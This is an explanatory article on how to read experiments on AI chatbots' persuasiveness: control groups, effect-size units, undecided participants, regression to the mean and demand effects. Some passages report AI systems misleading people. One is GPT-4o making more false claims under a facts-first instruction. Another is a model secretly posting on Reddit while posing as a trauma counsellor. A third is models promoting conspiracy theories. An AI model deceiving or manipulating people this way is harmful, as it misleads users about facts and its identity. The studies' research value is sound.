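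Random effects can't correct for whom the researchers recruited. All 19 canvassers came from one British firm, so even a perfect estimate of τ would be weak evidence about salespeople or politicians.

The policy issues in a persuasion study are also a sample. Hackenburg and colleagues used 10, and the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across them. Their model treats issues as fixed, so the interval around the average lead leaves out the uncertainty from choosing these 10. A rough calculation suggests that including it would widen an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points to about 2, too little to erase the lead. The choice probably also favoured the humans, because the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue best. Kalla's experiment had 3,160 participants but covered a single economic policy, so its estimate of 0.36 SD is precise for that policy but much less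 certain for politics in general.

A meta-analysis with many participants can still include too few studies to explain why their results differ. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues covers 17,422 participants but only 12 estimates. The researchers tried to explain the differences between those estimates by language model, topic and format together, which meant fitting six coefficients to 12 data points. This analysis accounted for 82% of the variation between studies and implied that GPT-3-era models were more persuasive than GPT-4-era ones. The researchers warn that this may be overfitting, in which a statistical model with too many adjustable parts fits the noise in the data.

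Finally, any one study tests only a few AI models, and models differ in how persuasive they are. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four developers and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A study that tested only Grok would have given a lower estimate of what "AI" can do, however many people took part. Testing one model is enough for a claim about that model. Hackenburg and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.6 in their donation experiment. It had consistently been the most persuasive model in their earlier studies, so the result is better evidence of what a strong model can do than of what a typical one does.

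## More persuasive than what?

Researchers who test a persuasive chatbot can compare it with four main alternatives, and each comparison answers a different question.

| What the comparison group gets | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| No treatment | The combined effect of the whole session, including the novelty of chatting with an AI |
| A chat on a neutral topic (active control) | The effect of the persuasive content |
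| A written message arguing the same side | What conversation adds to text |
| A conversation with a human persuader | Whether AI does better than that kind of person in that format |

The choice of comparison can make AI's measured advantage almost three times as large. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the same AI conversations moved people about 12.9 points further than a neutral chat did, but only 4.6 points further than elite debaters did.

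### Conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested what conversation adds. Nearly 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after the experiment. Those in the main treatment groups talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 positions using one of eight strategies chosen at random. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

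Other participants read a 200-word message instead. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than reading its message, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These percentages imply that the message alone moved people about 7 points, so a text that takes a minute to read had around two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

This comparison keeps the author the same but not the amount of material, since nine minutes of chat usually contain more arguments than 200 words. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to give the second group a message as long as the chatbot's side of the conversation. Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a chatbot that personalised its arguments did worse in debate than static arguments. Chatbots with a simple prompt or statistics did about as well as static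 arguments, and a system that combined personalisation with statistics did better.

The content of the conversations also mattered. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first), did worse than the simple instruction. The number of checkable factual claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had already trained as assistants. Personalisation added less than half a point.

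The evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people is weaker, because the researchers randomised the instruction, not the number of claims. Telling a model to use evidence may also change its tone or the length of its replies. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues later used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction made little difference to three of their four models and cut the effect of the fourth, GPT-4.1, from 17 points to 13.

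The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also less accurate when told to use facts. It made over 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. However, telling a model to invent information did not make it detectably more persuasive, so the falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a source of the persuasive effect.

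### AI against people who are good at this

Since nobody in that study talked to a human persuader, it could not show whether AI is more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three experiments on policy attitudes. They randomly matched participants in real time with an AI or a human for a text conversation, without telling them which it was. The AI models used the facts-first strategy, and the human persuaders differed in how selectively they were recruited, how much they were paid and how much they prepared.

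| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, bonuses, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, bonuses, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
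| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policy issues. Laypeople and debaters earned bonuses averaging around £8 per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

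Each of the four leads has an interval of about 1.5 points either way, so chance doesn't explain any of them. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the opponent. A study that recruited only random laypeople, as much earlier research did, would have reported a lead nearly twice as large as the one over debaters. Expertise is also specific to the task. The canvassers raise money for charity, and on policy questions they did slightly worse than the laypeople who advanced through the tournament, though that difference may be due to chance.

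In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but became only 1.0 point more persuasive (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

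That 4.1 should be compared with 6.0, not 4.6. The 6.0 is the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters when only AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment are counted, while the 4.6 uses the AI's average over all three experiments. The choice of AI conversations can therefore change the lead by more than a point.

### Slowing the AI down

An uncoached debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length in some conversations in the second experiment, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per message. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. The interval of −1.7 to 1.6 is consistent with only a small advantage for either side.

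The interface in the original contest hindered the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Typing is also slower than speaking. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, close to the AI's 294. Much of the AI's advantage in volume might therefore disappear over the telephone, although it would still have more facts to draw on. The paper's title now limits the claim to text, having changed from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

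Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes the limits on the AI's speed and length as a handicap that let the humans catch up. That is fair if the question is who would win over more people by text. A campaign with a fast chatbot has no reason to slow it down, so the unrestricted figure is the relevant one. The restricted test measures whether the AI makes a better case than an expert given the same time and number of words. Apparently the AI does not, but it probably makes a better case than most people. The slowed AI's effect was close to 10 points, about twice that of the random laypeople, although no experiment compared those two groups directly.

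The number of factual claims may explain the advantage. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

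But the researchers changed speed and length together. Waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences could make people lose interest, regardless of their content. Testing long messages delivered slowly and short ones delivered at once would separate the effects of speed and length.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a human, which fits the idea that AI's advantage comes from volume. However, when GPT-4 also received personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the humans while still writing less, so volume may not be the only source of that advantage.

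### When the format changes too

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with human campaigning, but their two treatments differed in much more than whether a human or a chatbot made the argument. In the immigration part of their first experiment, one group watched a video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Another group discussed the same policy with a chatbot, and a third watched an unrelated video. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the human video by 13.5.

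The human video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, long enough for perhaps 75 to 150 words. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns. The chatbot group received at least four times as many words, in writing instead of speech, and in response to their own comments. Any of these differences could have produced a gap between the groups, even if a human had written the chatbot's messages.

The chatbots' effect was 50% larger than the video's. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4.5's conversations had almost exactly the same advantage over its own written messages. The two studies used different scales and populations, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a change of format could account for a gap of this size.

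Format probably doesn't fully explain the result. An earlier study by some of the same researchers also compared a chatbot with short human videos and found no significant difference. If the format guaranteed a lead, the older model should have led too.

The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate of its effect from that earlier study. The estimate was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted it for differences between the two sets of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is 1.4 times the first figure and 2.3 times the second. The follow-up experiment with newer models had no human group.

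A campaign choosing between an advertisement and a chatbot can reasonably compare the two as complete packages, but that comparison doesn't show whether AI argues better than people.

### Why the earlier studies average out to nothing

The seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled found almost no difference, on average, between AI and human persuaders. The pooled estimate was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had an SD of 28, 0.02 SD would be about half a point.

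The average is a poor forecast for any one kind of contest, because the 12 estimates behind it differ a lot. About 76% of the variation between them appears to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance, which is unsurprising given how varied the studies were. Seven of the estimates concern single written messages and five concern conversations. Most measured people's attitudes, but one measured whether people taking a quiz went along with the persuader, and two used ratings of how effective a message seemed. Nearly half of the participants came from the earlier study with the short human videos.

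The search for studies also ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that recent studies find AI ahead because they test frontier models in live conversation. This is plausible, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation helps and that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. But the meta-analysis offers little support for this explanation. Model, format and topic made no detectable difference when tested separately, and the analysis that combined them had too few data points to be reliable.

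### One result in seven sizes

Even with a sensible comparison, the choice of unit can make the same result sound impressive or trivial. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, 900 participants rated a proposition from 1 to 5, spent about ten minutes debating it from an assigned side, and rated it again. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had been given their personal details (such as age, education and political affiliation) ended up closer to their opponent's side than those who debated another person. The first three rows below are from the paper, and the rest are rough conversions.

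| Way of reporting the difference | Figure |
|---|---|
| Odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 81% higher |
| How often GPT-4 was more persuasive, leaving out ties | 64.4% of the time |
| Average on the 1 to 5 scale | 0.36 |
| The same average on a 0 to 100 scale | 9 points |
| Standard deviations | 0.3 |
| Position of GPT-4's average participant among those who debated humans | 62nd percentile |
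| Share of "minds changed" | 36%, 9% or something else |

The first figure is the easiest to misread, because 81% higher odds does not mean 81% more people. Suppose 30 people in 100 would agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, which is about 44 people in 100, a gain of 14 points. If only 5 in 100 would have agreed, the same odds ratio raises the number to 9. Whatever the starting point, the gap cannot exceed

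(√1.812 − 1) / (√1.812 + 1) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 points.

The 64.4% is the odds ratio converted to a probability, 1.812 / (1 + 1.812). It leaves out ties, which are common on a five-point scale, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 won nearly two-thirds of its debates. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of all comparisons and the human in 21%.

The share of people who changed their minds is the least informative measure, because it counts a small shift the same as a complete reversal. An average is also ambiguous, since a difference of 0.36 could mean that 36 people in 100 moved one step, or that 9 moved from one end of the scale to the other. *Tailored Truths* reports both the average shift and the probability of any shift in the intended direction, which is good practice.

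None of these figures measures how far people moved. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, people who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average, and people who debated the personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 towards it. So about 60% of the gap between the two groups came from people moving away from human opponents. They may have persuaded themselves of their assigned side, since they had to argue for it before reading any reply. Because every participant debated, we can't tell how GPT-4's effect compares with no debate at all.

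The choice of comparison also caused an error in the published paper, which originally reported that GPT-4 with personal details was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with p = 0.07 and an interval for the odds running from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. GPT-4 with personal details was still more persuasive than humans, and GPT-4 without them was still not detectably so, but that contrast does not establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

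Percentiles can exaggerate even more than odds when they rank persuaders instead of the people being persuaded. Human persuaders in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues differed from one another by an SD of only about 0.7 points, so someone 0.7 points better than average would be at the 84th percentile. The researchers estimated that a new persuader from any of their lay or debater groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. That puts the AI above the 99.9th percentile of human persuaders, though it led those groups by between 4 and 8 points.

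A percentile also depends on who is in the ranking. Linch cites two results for GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. Contractors for OpenAI rated its arguments and placed them at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, counted how often real users changed their minds, and put it at the 98th percentile of users. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what AI can do. That may be true, but the two tests measured different things. In the second, the AI also posed as a trauma counsellor, among other people, and this lying may partly explain its higher rank.

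## Why does it matter whether participants were undecided?

Some persuasion tests recruit only undecided people, as Dispatches did, and others count how many opponents a chatbot wins over. Participants' initial views can affect the result in four ways, and a control group corrects for only two of them.

| What happens | Whom it affects most | Does a randomly assigned control group correct for it? |
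|---|---|---|
| Weakly held views move easily | Undecided people | No. The effect is real but may not apply to anyone else |
| A forced choice turns "don't know" into an apparent conversion | Undecided people | Yes, if both groups face the same choice |
| Extreme first answers drift back towards the average | Strong supporters and opponents | Yes |
| People who already agree have little room to move | Supporters | No. It limits how large an effect can be |

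### A conversion rate without any persuasion

Suppose a producer recruits 100 undecided voters, shows 50 of them a campaign for Party A and the other 50 a campaign for Party B, and neither campaign has any effect. At the end, 80 participants say they are still undecided, and the other 20 vote for A or B more or less at random. About 10 of those 20 vote for the party whose campaign they saw, which gives a "conversion rate" of 10%.

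If the producer removes the third option, all 100 have to toss the coin and about 50 pick the intended party. The conversion rate is then about 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Hidden leanings can push it higher. If 70 of the 100 already lean towards A but aren't ready to say so, a campaign for A aimed at all 100 will "convert" 70% even if it has no effect.

A control group that saw no campaign and filled in the same ballot would also split 50–50 (or 70–30), so the estimated effect would be zero. Forcing a choice is not wrong in itself, since voters face a similar choice on polling day, although they can also stay at home or vote for a smaller party. It becomes a problem when people can say "don't know" before the campaign but not after it.

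### Answers without opinions behind them

Some people who do choose a side have no real opinion either. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 50%. Converse concluded that many people had no view on these questions and answered almost at random. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

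If everyone either has a firm view or tosses a coin, the share s with firm views follows from

s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20

which gives s = 0.3, so seven people in ten would be tossing a coin. That is probably too many. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look inconsistent.

Whatever the cause, 7 people in 20 switched sides without anyone trying to persuade them. Chance switching should be rarer in a chatbot experiment, because Converse's interviews were two years apart and people asked twice within an hour will mostly remember their first answer. But chance switching still makes raw conversion rates hard to interpret. In the expert comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some of those people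 might also have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat. The AI's lead of 16.5 points is more informative, because chance switching should be about equally common in both groups.

Non-attitudes are also easy to change. People without a settled view put together an answer from whatever comes to mind, which after a long one-sided conversation will mostly be the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot really has changed their answer, but the same conversation might have much less effect on someone who has thought about the question for years.

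### Drift and room to move

An answer on a 0 to 100 scale reflects a person's usual view plus passing influences, such as mood or a careless click. People who answer 10 therefore include many who usually feel more positive and happened to answer low this time. When researchers ask again, the group's average moves towards the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If answers are equally spread out both times, then

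expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of answers when nothing happens in between. With an average of 50 and an r of 0.8, people who first answered 10 will average 18 the second time. In a before-and-after comparison, a chatbot arguing in favour would get credit for those 8 points. If it talked to people who started at 90, it would appear to put them off by 8 points.

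In this example, people who start at 50 don't drift on average, and they can move 50 points either way. Recruiting undecided people therefore avoids two of the four problems while making the other two worse.

Participants who already agree with a position have less room to move toward it. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument is. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement but only 3.7 at the 75th. They suggest that this may partly reflect less room for change, and it could even be the whole explanation. Suppose those percentiles were scores of 30 and 70, and each persuader moved people by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 100. The distances would be 70 and 30 points, a ratio of 2.3, which is about the ratio of 8.7 to 3.7. The AI would then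 have the same proportional advantage with both groups, and its lead would be smaller among people who already agreed only because they had less room to move.

The choice of participants can considerably change the effect a study reports. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the most persuasive setup in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* moved people by an estimated 16 points on average, but by 26 points among those who initially disagreed. A study that recruited only people who disagreed would have reported an effect over 60% larger for the same chatbot.

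### Voters who had mostly decided

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments run before three national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated their preference again. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates. None of the experiments included a neutral chat, so the fair comparison is between participants whose chatbots supported opposing candidates.

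| Election | Participants | Gap between the opposed chatbots (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2024, Harris and Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada 2025, Carney and Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland 2025, Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The average effect of a single chatbot is half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the US and 5 in Canada and Poland. The Canadian and Polish gaps come from chatbots with the standard instructions. When the researchers told chatbots not to use facts, the gaps shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

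Press coverage of the American experiment mostly used different numbers. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), or more than two points according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. These are before-and-after changes among people who initially opposed the candidate the chatbot promoted, the group in which drift towards the middle would look most like persuasion.

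But drift probably explains little of the 3.9 points. Lin and colleagues' published regression implies a gap of about 3.7 points between the two chatbots among fairly committed Trump supporters (one SD to Trump's side of the average). These supporters would have drifted equally whichever chatbot they talked to, so drift can't explain this gap. The pro-Trump chatbot may have contributed part of it, but most of these people had little room to become more pro-Trump.

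Drift is easier to see in a question about turnout. Among Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, those who had been less than certain to vote became 5.4 points more likely to say they would, while those who had been 100% certain became 1.2 points less likely. The chatbot is unlikely to have encouraged the first group and discouraged the second. Across all Carney supporters, the two chatbots' effects on turnout differed by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.7. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar dip among the most certain Polish voters to regression to the mean.

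The experiments provide little evidence about undecided voters as such, because the researchers classified every participant as a supporter of one candidate or the other. In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Nai and Vargiu asked what a score of 50 would mean. It could mean equal support for both candidates, equal dislike or no interest in either. They also asked whether making people weigh two candidates against each other inflated the effect. The researchers replied that they found similar shifts on a separate question about voting, which allowed for third parties and abstention.

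That reply works well for the US, but the Polish results suggest that the number of options can matter. When participants said how they would vote in the first round, which had many candidates, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot raised his share by 6.3 points compared with the rival chatbot. The effect roughly doubled, to 13.3 points, when the same people considered a run-off between Nawrocki and Trzaskowski. For Trzaskowski, the figures were 9.5 and 11.4. Random assignment means that the chatbots caused these shifts. The analysis was exploratory and the intervals are wide, but the larger run-off effects make sense, since people who favour a minor candidate can change their minds about the two front-runners without changing their first-round vote.

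### A ballot measure on psychedelics

Lin and colleagues also tested 501 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. They sorted participants by their initial support and had the chatbot argue against the views of those who felt strongly, so everyone had room to move on the scale in the direction the chatbot argued.

| Initial support (0 to 100) | Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
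|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | "Vote yes" chatbot against a control chatbot | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | "Vote yes" chatbot against a "vote no" chatbot | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Over 80 | "Vote no" chatbot against a control chatbot | 5.6 | 2.3 to 8.9 |

People in the middle seem to have moved most because their figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing opposite sides. One chatbot accounts for about 11 points of it, less than the 14.8 points for strong opponents, although with only 99 opponents the difference could easily be due to chance. Undecided people were therefore not clearly easier to persuade than people who were firmly against. Strong supporters moved least, but not for lack of room, since they could have fallen by more than 80 points. They may have held firmer views, or the case against legalisation may have been weaker.

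### Theories people were unsure about

Recruiting undecided people can be the best design for some questions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side assigned at random. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, average belief started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot debunked it.

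The researchers wanted to know whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. If they had promoted theories to sceptics and debunked them to believers, any difference in effect might have come from the many psychological differences between the two groups. Undecided people can receive either treatment, and their beliefs have about as much room to rise as to fall, so the comparison is fair. The researchers found no detectable difference between promoting and debunking (1.5 points in favour of promotion, interval −1.0 to 4.0).

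The experiments had no control group that chatted with the AI about a neutral topic. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups still holds, but it is less certain that promotion and debunking had equal effects. If belief would have fallen by 3 points on its own, promotion really added 16.6 points and debunking removed only 9.1. Costello and colleagues left out the control group because in earlier studies of this type, people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs, so the error is probably small.

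Choosing unsure people also makes the effects look larger in standard deviations. Everyone started near the middle, so the initial answers had an SD of only about 11 points. This is why the 13.6 points equal 1.19 SD, which would otherwise be extraordinary for a single conversation.

Many of these beliefs seem to have been weakly held. One participant in the second experiment started out 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, was 99% confident after talking to the chatbot, and was 10% confident after a second chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than they had been at the start.

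Later experiments in the series found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the effect of promotion to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 points or more, but GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories. These results apply to people who were unsure to begin with, and Costello and colleagues leave open whether AI could make sceptics doubt or believers more entrenched.

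### Do undecided voters matter more?

A defender of tests like the Dispatches experiment could reply that undecided voters are the right people to study because they settle close elections, and that is a good reason to study them. Suppose an election is heading for a tie, 6% of voters are undecided, and all of them talk to a chatbot that switches 10 in every 100 of their votes from Party B to Party A. Party A then wins this group by 60% to 40%, and the election by 1.2 points.

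But someone who applied the same effect to all voters would wrongly predict a 20-point landslide. A headline about AI "changing voters' minds" encourages this mistake. Undecided voters also differ from one another. Someone still torn between two parties after months of thought may be much harder to persuade than someone who has paid no attention, and the inattentive person may not vote at all.

### Unfamiliar issues

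An entire public can be nearly undecided about an obscure question, so the choice of issue raises the same problem as the choice of participants. The same researchers used similar conversations in the American presidential experiment and the Massachusetts one, but the effect was several times larger in Massachusetts. In the peer review, they suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference.

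The Canadian and Polish results fit this explanation fairly well. Neither Carney nor Nawrocki had won a public election before, so voters had less to judge them by. Preferences were also less fixed in those countries. People's first answers and the chatbot they talked to together accounted for 94% of the variation in final answers in the US, but only about 80% in Canada and Poland. Some of the extra unexplained variation may come from the chatbots, which could have persuaded some people much more than others.

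Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference in the expert comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI led humans by 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and by 5.4 at the 75th. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which AI-written messages also changed attitudes on familiar, polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

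Some choices of topic may lead a study to underestimate persuasion. Participants in the election experiments discussed the policy issue or, for half the Americans, the personal quality that mattered most to them. A reviewer pointed out that people may hold their firmest views on those subjects. The researchers agreed that assigning a topic might have produced larger effects.

### Volunteers from online panels

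Most of these participants came from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for money. The American election experiment recruited 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents from two panels, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Even if a sample matches the electorate's politics, its members may be unusually willing to talk to a chatbot.

In response to an anonymous peer reviewer, the researchers conceded that people who join panels and choose studies involving AI "may show larger effects than those who do not opt in". Dropping out was a smaller concern, because 94% of the 2,457 Americans who finished the first set of questions completed the study, and the completion rate did not differ detectably between the two chatbots.

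The size of the bias is hard to estimate because panel members may differ from the public in ways that have opposite effects. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points. Lin and colleagues also found larger effects among people who trusted AI, but they detected no difference for regular users in Canada or Poland.

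If the conspiracy experiments had included only their least movable participants, they would still have found a substantial effect, though a smaller one. The estimated gap between promotion and debunking was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants, compared with 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Reweighting the volunteers cannot show how people who would never agree to talk to a chatbot would have responded, because those people are missing from both the treatment and control groups.

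## Are participants saying what they think the researchers want?

Participants in a persuasion study can usually work out what it is about. They rate a policy, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate the policy again. Someone who hasn't changed her mind may still raise her rating a few points, to be helpful or to avoid looking stubborn. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

This concern comes largely from *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), which argued that volunteers try to be "good subjects" whose behaviour helps the experiment succeed. Orne's team wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse it. They gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each with 224 additions to do, and took away the volunteer's watch. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. Other volunteers had to tear each finished sheet into at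 least 32 pieces, and they also carried on for hours. They later said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

Orne also noticed that when people take the same test before and after a treatment, they can tell that the researchers expect a change. If the treatment is a persuasive chatbot, they can also tell in which direction.

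Television adds an audience, and even one observer can change how people behave. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) cites experiments in Sierra Leone where the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away in an economic game. The Dispatches producers used a cover story, so participants could only infer the hoped-for vote from a one-sided feed. Participants' comments after the reveal are more open to doubt, because by the time they said their anger was real, they knew what the producers were trying to show.

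Demand effects can also hide persuasion. Orne suspected that people who see too clearly what the experimenter wants "lean over backwards to be honest" and end up biased the other way.

### Why a neutral chat doesn't solve it

Random assignment doesn't prevent demand effects, because the treatment itself creates them:

measured effect = true effect + demand in the chatbot group − demand in the control group

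The two demand terms cancel if both groups exaggerate equally, but in most chatbot studies the treatment group probably exaggerates more. A participant who has just heard ten minutes of arguments for a four-day school week has reason to think the researchers want her to warm to it, which she wouldn't have after a chat about houseplants. If the treatment group exaggerates by 3 points and the control group by none, only 4 points of a measured 7-point effect are persuasion.

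Comparing two persuaders who argue for the same position reduces this risk. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, so any wish to please the researchers should have affected both groups about equally. The AI's lead over elite debaters is therefore less vulnerable to this bias than its effect relative to a neutral chat. The protection is incomplete because the AI's long, instant replies make it easy to recognise.

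Comparing chatbots that argue for opposite sides makes the problem worse. If each group exaggerates by one point in its own chatbot's direction, the gap between them grows by two points.

### Hiding the purpose

Researchers often use cover stories. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, mention a study of racial attitudes that told participants it was about "people and places in the news". A cover story is harder to use when the treatment is an open argument. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) told participants only that they would interact with a chatbot, and didn't draw attention to its persuasive framing. But afterwards it asked them "to reassess your opinion on public expenditures", which sounds a lot like an invitation to change it.

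Another option is to separate the outcome question from the conversation, by placing it among unrelated questions or asking it days later in what looks like a different survey. Researchers can also skip the first rating, so that nothing signals an expected change, but they then need more participants. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance, so a study without it needs about 2.8 times as many participants for the same precision. Skipping the first rating may be unnecessary. A 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, described in *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, found that asking beforehand made estimates more precise without biasing them.

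Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Orne warned that a "pact of ignorance" can make their answers unreliable, because participants suspect that knowing too much will spoil their data, and the experimenter does not want to find out that they knew.

People can't tailor their responses to what they think researchers want if they don't know they are in an experiment. The Zurich researchers' secret posts on r/ChangeMyView avoided the problem this way, but experimenting on people without their knowledge raises obvious ethical objections.

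### Telling people the hoped-for answer

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately told participants what behavior they expected, to see how far this could move the results. In an investment game, for example, they told some participants they were expected to invest more than they normally would, and told others they were expected to invest less. If these hints are at least as strong as any already in the study, the average without any hints lies between the two groups' averages.

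Researchers can apply the method to a chatbot experiment by adding four groups. The averages below are invented and extend the earlier example of the four-day school week to include hints.

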